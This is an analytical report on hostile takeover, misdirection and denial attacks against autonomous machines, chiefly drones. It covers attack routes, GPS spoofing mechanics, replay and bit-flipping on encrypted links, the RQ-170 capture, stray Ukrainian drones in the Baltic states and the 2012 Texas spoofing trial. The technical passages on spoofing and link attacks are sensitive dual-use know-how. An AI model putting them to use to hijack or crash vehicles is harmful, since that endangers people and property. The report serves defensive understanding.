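# Cyberwar Infrastructure and the Protection of Autonomous Systems from Hostile Takeover

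## How an autonomous machine can be turned against its owner

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own actions. Drones are the most familiar kind; others include driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and uncrewed boats. These machines depend on radio signals, satellite navigation, parts from outside suppliers and a great deal of software. An adversary who interferes with any of these can sometimes stop the machine, mislead it or give it orders. The military stakes have grown quickly. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine.

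### Terms

Attacks on autonomous machines include takeover, misdirection and denial, though news reports tend to call them all hijackings. In a takeover, the machine carries out the adversary's commands. In misdirection, the adversary changes what the machine does by feeding it false information, without gaining command of it. In denial, the adversary stops a machine or a network from working, without steering it. Each kind of attack requires different defences. If a drone lands in hostile territory because its receiver worked out a false position, that is misdirection, and better security on its radio link would not have prevented it. Misdirection can resemble takeover, since an adversary who can falsify a drone's position for long enough can more or less steer it, but he still cannot order it to switch on its camera or drop what it carries.

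Cordula Droege, a legal expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls the concept of cyberwarfare "somewhat nebulous" in the ICRC's *No legal vacuum in cyber space*. She uses the term narrowly to mean methods of warfare that rely on information technology and are used in an armed conflict. The law of war applies when a state uses a cyber operation to support physical fighting in an existing conflict. The ICRC considers it unsettled whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict when it is the only hostile act between two states. According to the ICRC's *Cyber and information operations and international humanitarian law*, most cyber operations of recent years took place outside armed conflicts. The narrow definition would therefore leave out much of what a defender has to deal with, so a wider one, covering hostile computer attacks by states in war or peace,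 is better suited to protecting machines. Militaries usually classify radio attacks separately, as electronic warfare, but a drone's owner has to worry about both kinds of attack.

Definitions of autonomy mostly come from arguments about weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American military, sorts them by what the operator still has to do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the Pentagon was reviewing the directive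 in the summer of 2026, argues that people routinely conflate these terms.

In September 2026, the 128 states party to a convention on indiscriminate and excessively injurious weapons agreed on a text containing a common description of autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and one campaign group called it "substantially diluted". Its definition covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft from the previous December, had nearly the same wording. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair explains that the description is based on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt versions based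 on the purpose it was designed for.

For security, a machine is better classified by what it can do than by how its owner uses it. Just Security cites the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself while its operator makes the final decision to strike. If only a setting or a procedure keeps such a machine from striking on its own, an intruder who controls its software has no reason to respect that restriction. The weapons definitions are also too narrow in that an unarmed surveillance drone is well worth stealing, yet the Pentagon's directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.

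Defensive infrastructure is the equipment, networks, staff and procedures that keep machines and essential services running under attack. It includes protected radio links, the systems that issue keys and software updates, backup navigation, spare power and repair crews. Its purpose is resilience, which means keeping essential functions going and restoring the rest quickly. Some of it is civilian. For example, a drone that takes its commands over the mobile phone network stops receiving them when the network fails, even if nobody was targeting the drone.

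### The routes into one surveillance drone

A small drone might be sent to film a stretch of railway for an hour and return. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes the parts that such drones share. A flight controller, which is a small computer, reads the sensors and drives the motors. A radio connects it to a ground station, where the operator sets the route and monitors the drone's reports. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) divides the mission into seven stages: planning, system checks, launch, flight, return, post-landing inspection, and an emergency stage that can interrupt any of the others. Attackers can find something to exploit at each stage.

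An attacker can compromise a machine before its owner first switches it on by tampering with a component during production or distribution. The same tampering may well affect every machine that uses the part. Shrestha and colleagues warn that such a component may be hard to detect once the drone is on its mission. An attacker can also exploit later updates to the firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. The attacker obtains the official update, takes it apart, alters it, reassembles it and tries to get it installed. If the drone accepts the altered version, the attacker has complete control.

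An intruder on the ground station computer, where the operator plans the route, gains the operator's powers. He can move the waypoints, watch the video and send commands that pass every check on board because they come from the right place. He may also be able to divert the drone without sending a command, since ground systems often keep flight paths and no-fly zones in a database, and altering an entry is enough to send the drone somewhere else. Keeping the computer off the internet gives only partial protection, because removable drives can still carry malicious software onto it, as they did at an American drone base in 2011.

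A drone in flight relies on its control link, which carries commands to the drone and reports back from it. The link may be a direct radio connection, WiFi, the mobile phone network or a satellite connection. An attacker who listens to an unprotected link gets the drone's video and position. An attacker can also cut the drone off by jamming the link, which means overwhelming the signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. An attacker gains more by sending the drone commands. Shrestha and colleagues describe a takeover in which the attacker first jams the link to break the pairing between the drone and its controller, then pairs the drone with his own controller.

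Satellite navigation relies on a separate, weakly protected radio signal. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so an attacker can broadcast slightly stronger counterfeits, a technique called spoofing. This lets the attacker influence where the drone goes. If the false signals indicate that the drone is 200 metres east of its true position, the autopilot flies west to correct the apparent error. The drone ends up 200 metres west of the railway while its instruments show it on course. Shrestha and colleagues call this easy to do. That is fair for a receiver that checks nothing else, but a drone that compares GPS with its accelerometers and gyroscopes has a chance of detecting a sudden jump. Jamming the same signal is cruder and leaves the drone without a GPS position.

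Attackers can also deceive a drone through its other sensors. Small, deliberate changes to what a camera sees can cause the machine-learning software to misinterpret the image, and the drone may swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist. An attacker can use this to gain some control over the drone's movements or to hide what it was sent to film.

Flaws in the onboard software can give the attacker much more. In a buffer overflow, the classic case, a program reserves a fixed space in memory for an incoming message, say 64 bytes, but never checks the message's length. If the attacker sends 200 bytes, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. At best this crashes the program, and at worst it makes the computer run instructions that the attacker put in the message. The attacker can then falsify sensor readings or rewrite the control rules. The message may well arrive over the control link,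 so the routes of attack overlap here.

Battery power limits how long a drone can fly, so an attacker who drains the battery can end the mission early and sometimes force a landing in a place that suits him. Shrestha and colleagues mention malicious code that keeps the processor busy until the battery runs down. On a small drone the motors normally use far more power than the computer, so this probably matters more for a machine that sits waiting for days than for one in flight. A false obstacle or false position that forces a detour would waste more of a flying drone's energy. Wireless charging adds another vulnerability, because a field or beam that charges the owner's drone may also charge a stranger's.

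Anyone who physically captures a drone gets its recordings and route, often from an ordinary memory card, and has unlimited time to search its firmware for flaws that the rest of the fleet shares. They may also extract its secret keys. Some emergency procedures erase sensitive flight data for this reason, but they work only if the drone still has power and a working computer.

### Keys, encryption and authentication

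A secret key is a long random number that only the drone and the ground station should have. Encryption uses it to scramble a message so that an eavesdropper without the key cannot read it. Authentication uses a key to check that a message came from someone who holds the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender usually computes a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs from the tag.

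Encryption alone does not protect an autonomous machine from takeover, because an enemy who cannot read its commands can still send it commands in at least two ways.

The simpler attack is replay, in which the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. For example, he might record an encrypted transmission, see the drone turn for home, and play the recording back the next day. He doesn't need to know the key or read the message, because it is a real command that the drone can decrypt. The remedy is to include a counter in each message and have the drone refuse any number it has already received. The counter also needs authentication, or the attacker may be able to alter it.

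He can also change a message without reading it. Many ciphers work by combining each bit of the message $m$ with a bit of a secret stream $k$, giving $c = m \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ means "flip the bit of $m$ if the bit of $k$ is 1". The drone applies $k$ again and recovers $m$. If the attacker flips some bits $d$ along the way, the drone recovers

$$ (c \oplus d) \oplus k = m \oplus d, $$

which is the original command with exactly those bits flipped. Say the command sets the altitude to 100 metres, or 01100100 in binary. Flipping the second bit, worth 64, gives 00100100, and the drone descends to 36 metres. The attacker has to know or guess where the altitude sits in the message, which is not difficult when the format is public. A tag defeats him, because he cannot compute the right one for the altered command.

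If every drone held the secret used to approve software updates, an enemy who captured one could approve his own. Manufacturers can instead sign updates with a private key that stays at the factory and give each drone a mathematically related public key, which can check signatures but not make them. The drone still needs protected hardware or code to do the checking, which engineers call the root of trust. An attacker who can rewrite it can make the drone accept any update.

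These measures protect messages between key holders. They do not prevent jamming, and authenticating commands does not stop false GPS signals from misleading the machine. They also do not help when an intruder at the ground station uses the genuine key.

### Needing the link, or not needing it

Encryption can't keep a jammed channel open, so the designer has to decide what the drone does when the commands stop. It might land, fly home, circle until the signal returns, or carry on. The enemy can plan around each choice. A drone that lands when it loses contact comes down wherever someone switches on a jammer. If it flies home by GPS, a spoofer can divert it with false signals.

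War has favored machines that keep operating after they lose their control link. According to Just Security, the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, has sensors and software that let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly choose its own targets. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets, but each drone could adjust its flight path even after losing the pilot's signal. Jamming the control link is much less effective against such machines.

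The owner of a drone that operates without commands may be unable to call it back. Such a drone can still receive commands, and it is sensible to build in a properly authenticated recall, but the same jamming that makes independence attractive also blocks the recall. The Pentagon's directive requires that a weapon stay within a time and an area consistent with its operators' intentions, and that it otherwise break off the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Obtaining that input requires a working link. The drone can break off without one, but it then has to know where it is, and a spoofer may have falsified its position.

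Without a pilot watching, a drone relies more on its sensors and software, and nobody is there to notice if an object such as a railway disappears from the picture. An altered update or a tampered component works just as well on a drone with no radio. Removing the radio link therefore deals with jamming and false commands but makes every remaining flaw harder to correct in flight. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the drone's job, since a surveillance drone that strays may only be lost, while an armed one can kill the wrong people.

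### What the evidence can establish

Field reports describe real conditions and real enemies, which no other source of evidence can fully reproduce. But they are weak evidence of what caused a failure. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, spoofing, cyberattack and supply-chain infiltration as causes of weapon failure, alongside human error and coding mistakes. Many of these look the same from the ground because in each case the drone stops responding. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts.

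A staged attack can show that a given method works against a given model running a given version of its software, because the researchers know exactly what they did. It cannot show how often an enemy would succeed without the researchers' access and preparation. Unlike any test, a mathematical proof that software meets its written specification (formal verification) covers every case the specification describes, including those nobody thought to try. It does not cover anything the specification leaves out, such as a faulty chip or a false satellite signal. Bench experiments measure physical quantities under controlled conditions, such as how much power an unauthorised receiver can draw from a wireless charger, but the results may not hold outdoors with everything moving.

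Exercises test people and organisations as well as machines. They often use a red team, people hired to attack a system to test it, and their value depends heavily on how much freedom that team gets. Under the Pentagon's directive, weapons should work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A red team that must follow a script cannot test a weapon against this demanding standard, because it cannot adapt.

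Shrestha and colleagues chose 547 articles for close analysis from an initial 25,390, then ranked attacks by likelihood and impact. Their review covers the published research thoroughly, but that research is biased because researchers tend to study systems they can buy, take apart and publish findings about. An enemy's successful method may never appear in a journal, so the likelihood ranking is closer to informed judgement than to a count of real attacks.

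## The record of captured and misdirected machines

Enemies have watched video from military drones, jammed the drones and sent them off course. There is much less evidence that an enemy has commanded one in war. Interception, in which an adversary reads what a machine transmits without changing what it does, is the easiest of these attacks and the best documented.

### Intercepted video

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces in Iraq had found recordings of Predator video on militants' laptops. The Predator was a large surveillance and strike drone that crews flew by satellite, often from the United States. The militants had intercepted its unencrypted video with SkyGrabber, a $26 program sold for picking up films and music from satellite internet broadcasts. Officials told the newspaper they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone.

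This evidence is strong because American troops had the recordings and their commanders had no reason to invent such an embarrassing weakness. *The Vulnerable Architecture of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi, 2017) says that the US military documented several such cases. It also lists American and British interception of Israeli drone video, so insurgents were not the only ones doing this. It recommends encrypting the link, although decryption takes some time.

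The militants could watch the video but could not steer the aircraft, because receiving a video signal gives no access to the command channel. Watching is still useful, because a person who sees his own house in the video knows to leave it. Some newer drones have the same weakness as the Predator. Many small attack drones in Ukraine send unencrypted analogue video, and soldiers on both sides carry receivers that show them the enemy pilot's view.

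### The American drone in Iran

On 4 December 2011, Iranian media announced that the country's forces had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone. Days later, state television showed an aircraft that looked almost undamaged, with banners hiding its underside. President Obama said that the United States had asked for it back, which left little doubt that it was American. How Iran got it is still disputed.

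Iranian reports first described the drone as shot down, and later as taken over by an electronic warfare unit. The most detailed account came from an Iranian engineer who spoke anonymously to The Christian Science Monitor that month. He said that the Iranians jammed the drone's control link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. By his account, it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it arriving at its base in Afghanistan, and its underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

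Even if the engineer's account is entirely true, the drone was not taken over. He said his side did not need to crack its remote-control signals. He described jamming the link, which is denial, and feeding the drone false positions, which is misdirection.

The NATO command in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over the west of the country the week before. American officials, mostly unnamed, blamed a malfunction and said they saw no sign of hostile action. They had reason to prefer this account, because a fault in one aircraft is less alarming than a method that would work on the rest of the fleet.

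There are good technical reasons to doubt the engineer's account. American military receivers can use an encrypted GPS signal that a spoofer cannot generate without the key. Iran might have jammed that signal to try to make the receiver fall back on the civilian one, but the United States has not disclosed whether the RQ-170 would do so. Aircraft of this kind also carry accelerometers and gyroscopes, which should have exposed any sudden jump in the GPS position. Landing an aircraft with false signals is harder than pulling it off course, because an error of a few metres in height can wreck it. Researchers later steered civilian drones with false GPS signals in controlled trials, which shows that the basic method can work, but those drones did not have military receivers.

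The condition of the RQ-170's airframe is evidence against a missile hit or a steep dive. It is consistent with a spoofed landing, but also with the drone losing its link, running low on fuel and gliding down onto flat desert. Iran certainly captured the aircraft, but its claim to have misdirected the drone is unproven. Either way, the capture was valuable to Iran, which later displayed what it called copies. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that closely resembled the RQ-170.

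### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic

Since March 2026, Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports near the borders of Estonia and Finland. Some of its drones have come down in Finland and the Baltic states instead. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) links the campaign to the war in Iran, which raised the price of oil and therefore Russia's income.

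Drones had strayed into the region in 2025 too, but several of those were Russian. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), two Russian Gerbera drones crossed into Lithuania from Belarus in July 2025, and one came down about 100 km inside the country carrying two kilograms of explosives. In August, a Ukrainian drone crashed near the town of Elva in south-central Estonia after a night of Ukrainian strikes on Russia.

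Several crashes followed in March 2026. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the first to 23 March, when a drone fell in the Varėna district of Lithuania during an attack on Primorsk. Two nights later, one drone exploded in south-eastern Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that two more came down in Finland on 29 March and that Ukraine apologised.

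The most politically damaging incident came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from Russia enter Latvian airspace* reports damage to four empty storage tanks. Nobody was hurt. Höller's (2026) *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* reports that the defence minister resigned three days later. The government collapsed soon afterwards.

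On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO mission shot down a drone south of Põltsamaa, in central Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes the drone as likely Ukrainian and says Russia was spoofing and jamming heavily at the time. It also says the drone crossed the country's south-eastern corner heading north-east. Põltsamaa lies north-west of that corner, so either the drone turned or the statement is wrong, which a flight track could settle.

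A week later Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, described a possible cause. He said that Russia now had 36 spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, its exclave between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports that he said the signals reach 450 km but did not explain how this was measured. Russia has frequently denied such accusations. Kuliesius was describing what the antennae can do, and the article does not quote him as saying that they steered any drone.

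The range matters because low-flying drones are hard to reach from the ground. Signals at GPS frequencies travel almost in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter. If the antenna is $h_1$ metres high and the receiver $h_2$ metres, the usual estimate of the greatest distance between them, in kilometres, is

$$ d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right). $$

An antenna at 100 metres can reach 450 km only if the receiver is nearly 10,000 metres up, where airliners cruise. A drone at 500 metres would be out of the antenna's line of sight beyond about 133 km. Rēzekne is more than 300 km from Kaliningrad, and Auvere is roughly 600 km away. Unless the drones flew very high or passed much closer to Kaliningrad on their way north, the 36 antennae probably did not send them to either place. Transmitters in mainland Russia are more likely to have done so. Forsal's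 *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, a Polish news report, says that Finnish authorities have identified Russian electronic warfare bases around St Petersburg as well as in Kaliningrad.

### Steered, or only thrown off course?

GPS spoofing can send a drone into a country that nobody chose. If a drone relies on GPS alone and a false signal shifts its measured position by $e$, it arrives at $p - e$ instead of its target $p$. To choose where a Ukrainian drone lands, the spoofer would have to know $p$, which Ukraine's planners keep secret, and control $e$ precisely for the rest of the flight.

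A cruder transmitter can give every receiver in range the same fixed position. A drone using that position keeps flying in the direction from there to its next waypoint, because its measured distance to the waypoint never shrinks. If the fixed position lies east of the waypoint, the drone flies west, as will later drones on similar routes. A transmitter meant only to protect a Russian port could therefore send a series of drones towards NATO territory.

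Navigation experts who spoke to The Telegraph described a similar mechanism, according to BB.lv, a Latvian news site. They said the drone's receiver is first jammed and then locks on to a counterfeit signal. The signal places the drone deeper inside Russia than it is, so the drone turns west. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, added that a spoofer can falsify the time. If the onboard computer registers a ten-year jump, it may restart or fail in mid-flight. That would be denial, since the drone loses control without anyone giving it a false route.

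The claim of deliberate steering comes mainly from Ukraine and Lithuania. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also used the word "deliberately". Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation so far, which seems to overrate it. Sybiha was explaining why his country's weapons had hit a friendly state, and the statement as quoted contains no technical evidence. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) also attributes the steering claim to Lithuania and sets it beside the count of 36 transmitters. The count shows only that Russia can spoof on a large scale, so placing it there makes the claim sound better supported than it is.

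Several officials closer to the investigations were more cautious. The Estonian general Riivo Valge said the Auvere drone had most likely hit the chimney "completely by chance", according to ERR News' *EDF commander*. An adviser at the Estonian defence ministry said only that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted", in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026). Long flights may also explain the drones' deviation, since some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, far enough for small navigation errors to grow.

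Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) says the main purpose of the equipment in Kaliningrad is to prevent drone attacks on Russian facilities. Kuliesius's observation that interference with mobile networks spikes during Ukrainian attacks fits that purpose. It would also fit deliberate steering, since in both cases the transmitters would be needed only when drones are coming. Russia may also have begun by defending its ports and then noticed a useful side effect. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official at Latvia's defence ministry, suggested something like this to The Times, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. He argued that sending a few drones over the border causes a lot of disorder at little cost. This gives Russia a motive but is not evidence that it steered any particular drone.

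Rēzekne is the hardest case to attribute to chance, because two drones hit the same oil depot, the kind of target Ukraine had been attacking in Russia. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested in European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) that both drones carried an early form of artificial intelligence. Such drones "search for targets pre-programmed into them", he said in remarks that the Kyiv Post also reported. On his account, Russian interference brought the drones to the wrong area, and their own software then targeted the oil tanks.

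Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, had ruled this out a day earlier. She told Schifrin and Kopelev, in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*, that the two drones Latvia examined were not of the type that chooses its own targets, and that the rest was classified. If she is right, GPS error could still explain the single point of impact, because two drones with the same programmed target $p$ and the same error $e$ would both arrive at $p - e$. It would not explain why there were oil tanks at $p - e$. That may have been a coincidence, or Russia may have chosen the spot, but to do so it would have had to know $p$, which is why precise steering is so difficult.

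### Findings since May

Later investigations have weakened some of the early claims. In March the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service said the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that prosecutors have since closed the case. They commissioned a forensic examination and consulted Ukrainian experts, but could not establish the drone's origin because the explosion had destroyed too much of it. The security service found no sign of a deliberate act against Estonia. That is some evidence against steering in this case, though such badly damaged wreckage could hardly have shown much either way.

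The investigation into the August 2025 crash in Estonia ended similarly. Investigators had wreckage, explosive residue and a probable route, which pointed to a Ukrainian drone, but they could not determine who had caused it to come down in Estonia, according to ComplexDiscovery, an online trade publication. More evidence would have required legal cooperation from Russia, which is not available. Finland's prosecutor has also ended the inquiries into the drones that fell there in the spring, according to Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026).

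NV's *Latvia: Two drones struck oil depot in Rezekne on May 7* reports that Latvian police concluded within about a day that two drones had struck the depot, and passed the case to the State Security Service. A separate military review examined how the armed forces had responded and found shortcomings. Its final report is secret, according to ČT24's *V lotyšských ozbrojených silách za incident s dronem nebude nikdo potrestán* (2026), a Czech version of a Latvian agency report.

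The incursions have continued. On 14 August allied fighters shot down a Ukrainian drone that had entered eastern Latvia from Belarus. Latvia's armed forces said Russian interference had probably diverted it, the Latvian site Jauns.lv reported, but did not name the drone's model, to protect Ukrainian capabilities. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November, during another attack on the Ust-Luga area.

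Misdirection is the most likely explanation for most of these flights, though denial is possible where a drone lost its position and wandered. The timing, the known interference and the number of similar incidents point to Russian electronic warfare, but the evidence about any single drone is much weaker. It is plausible that Russia deliberately pushes drones towards NATO countries, but the evidence for this is largely statements from governments with an interest in the answer. The public evidence that Russia chose the places the drones hit is weaker still, and nothing in these cases suggests a takeover.

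### Seizure and reuse in Ukraine

Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian drones in much the same way. On 26 November 2024 its air force reported a raid of 188 drones and said it had lost track of more than 90, probably because of jamming, while a few had flown towards Belarus. These are a combatant's own figures, and a drone lost from tracking may have crashed, strayed or gone on to hit something. The report is reasonable evidence of large-scale denial and misdirection, but it does not show how many drones each affected.

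Well-documented seizures by radio are much harder to find. Companies sell equipment that imitates the controller of common commercial drones and sends them a command to land, so the method is real, and both armies have claimed forced landings. But a video of an enemy drone landing in a field does not establish a takeover, because many drones land automatically when they lose the link, so ordinary jamming would look the same on video. A convincing case would need the drone's log of the commands it accepted, or footage of it doing something outside any emergency procedure, such as flying a new route on the captor's instructions.

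Soldiers can reuse a physically captured drone without any radio attack. They collect drones that have crashed or run out of power, replace the radio or the flight controller and fly them again, or strip them for parts. For a cheap drone, this is often simpler than breaking its security, because they can discard any component they cannot unlock.

Ukrainian developers may have started building countermeasures into their drones. Forbes reported in April 2025 on a Russian social media post about malicious code in captured Ukrainian drones. Some of the code could reportedly burn out the USB port or prevent anyone from reprogramming the drone. Other versions were said to let the Ukrainians locate the new operator or retake control of the drone. This is technically plausible, because a captor has to connect the drone to a computer to change its software. But the evidence is a Russian post about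 Ukrainian equipment, with no published analysis of the code.

Poland and Lithuania have also warned that Russia may be stockpiling captured Ukrainian drones for a staged attack on a NATO country, according to UNIAN. This is a warning, not a documented case. The possibility still complicates future investigations, because identifying a drone as Ukrainian would no longer show who launched it.

### What the record leaves out

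Much of the best evidence is secret for sensible reasons. A government that publishes how a Ukrainian drone went astray tells Ukraine's enemies which trick worked and what such drones carry. Outsiders therefore have to take officials' conclusions on trust, and two Latvian officials gave incompatible accounts of what happened at Rēzekne within two days.

Propaganda fills some of the gap. Russian media claimed in March that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian drones, and Russia's foreign intelligence service later said that Ukraine planned to strike from Latvia, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) reports. Latvia and Ukraine denied it. Wreckage can sometimes refute such stories or at least identify the aircraft. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified as of Ukrainian* (2026)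 identifies the 25 March drone from recovered debris. But debris rarely shows which signals the drone's receiver was picking up an hour before the crash.

The largest gap in the record is the number of failed attempts. Novaya Gazeta Europe counts at least 24 drone incidents in the Baltic states between the start of 2025 and 21 May 2026, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. According to Forsal, the Finnish armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in late March. Five crashes were reported in Finland and the Baltic states between 23 and 29 March, or about 0.2% of that number. This is not the success rate of spoofing, because the count omits misdirected drones that fell into the sea or a Russian forest, and Russia does not publish how many drones received its false signals and flew on to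 their targets. For the RQ-170, even a rough rate can't be estimated, because Iran has never disclosed how many other American drones it tried to bring down in the same way.

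## Staged takeovers by researchers

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin made a small uncrewed helicopter dive by sending it false GPS signals from a nearby hilltop. Because the team ran the attack, it knew what had caused the dive, whereas nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what caused the loss of the RQ-170. Researchers have since broken into commercial robots using a key shared by a whole fleet, and have used written signs to change the decisions of AI-driven machines.

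### The University of Texas trial

The loss of the RQ-170 prompted the work, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from WNCG, the university's wireless research group. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, doubted the Iranian engineer's story. But Congress had just told the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for civilian drones in American airspace, and those drones would navigate by civil GPS. The Department of Homeland Security let the team test its idea at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, provided it brought its own equipment and target.

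The team brought a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type that police forces used. It was about 1.5 metres long and weighed about 4.5 kilograms. Its autopilot used an extended Kalman filter to combine GPS with readings from an altimeter, a compass, accelerometers and gyroscopes. This software predicted the drone's next position from its motion and corrected the prediction with each new measurement. The team left all of this as the manufacturer had sold it.

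The GPS receiver also had a standard integrity check, which discards any satellite signal that disagrees with the rest. Humphreys testified in July 2012 that this check is useless against a spoofer because the counterfeit signals all agree with one another (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2013).

A GPS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive by aligning its own copy of the signal's code with the incoming one. The Texas spoofer received the real satellite signals and produced counterfeits that were aligned with them to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. At first the counterfeits were too weak for the receiver to detect. The spoofer then raised their power until the receiver tracked them instead, and shifted their timing to move the measured position. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone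 Hack*, count a receiver as completely captured once the counterfeits have moved 2 microseconds away from the real signals, which is about 600 metres at the speed of light, or once they are ten times as powerful. The team used the extra power at White Sands.

A false sideways position makes an autopilot correct in the wrong direction, as with the drone filming the railway. The dive at White Sands is harder to explain, because the Hornet Mini took its height from the altimeter and ignored the GPS height. However, it used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height between altimeter readings, so a false vertical speed was enough to make it dive.

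A simplified filter shows why. Let $h$ be the drone's real height, $\hat h$ the estimated height, $s$ the false climbing speed that the spoofer adds, and $k$ the weight that the filter gives to the altimeter. The estimate changes as

$$ \frac{d\hat h}{dt} = \left(\frac{dh}{dt} + s\right) + k\,(h - \hat h). $$

The autopilot holds $\hat h$ at the commanded height $h_0$, so the left side is zero, and the real height becomes

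$$ h(t) = h_0 - \frac{s}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right). $$

The drone therefore begins to fall at the speed of the false climb. The altimeter eventually stops the fall, but only $s/k$ below the commanded height. With illustrative values of 2 metres per second for the false climb and 0.1 per second for $k$, the drone would fall 20 metres. The testimony puts the Hornet Mini's hovering height at 15 metres and *Drone Hack* puts it at 18, so with these values it would hit the ground before the fall stopped.

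In the trial, a safety pilot took manual control when the aircraft was about three metres above the ground. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, say that the field test produced navigation errors that "cause the UAV to crash", presumably meaning that it would have crashed without the pilot. Across the tests at White Sands and an earlier rehearsal in the university's football stadium, the team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions, which they describe as "rudimentary control".

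Humphreys told Congress that his team had hijacked the drone, but the spoofer misdirected it without sending it any commands. Kerns and colleagues more precisely call a drone captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its own position and velocity.

### What a spoofer has to know

To capture the receiver smoothly and then steer the drone with any precision, the attacker needs to know the drone's true position to within a few metres and its velocity to within a few metres per second, in real time. In practice this means tracking it with radar or a laser. The tracking has to continue after capture, because the autopilot no longer corrects errors in the drone's real position and the attacker has to do it instead. The attacker also has to model how the autopilot reacts and work out its intended destination. Shepard and colleagues conclude that crashing a drone with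 a spoofer is not difficult but that fine control is. An attacker who only wants to confuse the navigation, and doesn't mind being detected, needs none of this information.

Michael Toscano, president of the drone industry's trade association, told the same committee that the team had kept the drone low, hovering and equipped with minimal safeguards, and that spoofing was much harder under real conditions. He was right about the hovering. A stationary target half a mile away, whose position and intentions the attackers already know, is about as easy as a target can be. His point about safeguards is weaker, since Humphreys testified that the drone's sensors and flight control were representative of those on much larger commercial aircraft.

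The two men agreed that an ordinary hacker could not build such a spoofer in 2012. Toscano said the software had taken the team four years. Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could do it in a year, with hardware costing $1,000 to $2,000. He also warned that an attacker could lease a GPS signal simulator, normally used as test equipment, for a few hundred dollars a week and use it as a cruder spoofer. Since then, cheap programmable radios and free signal-generating software have made crude spoofing easier.

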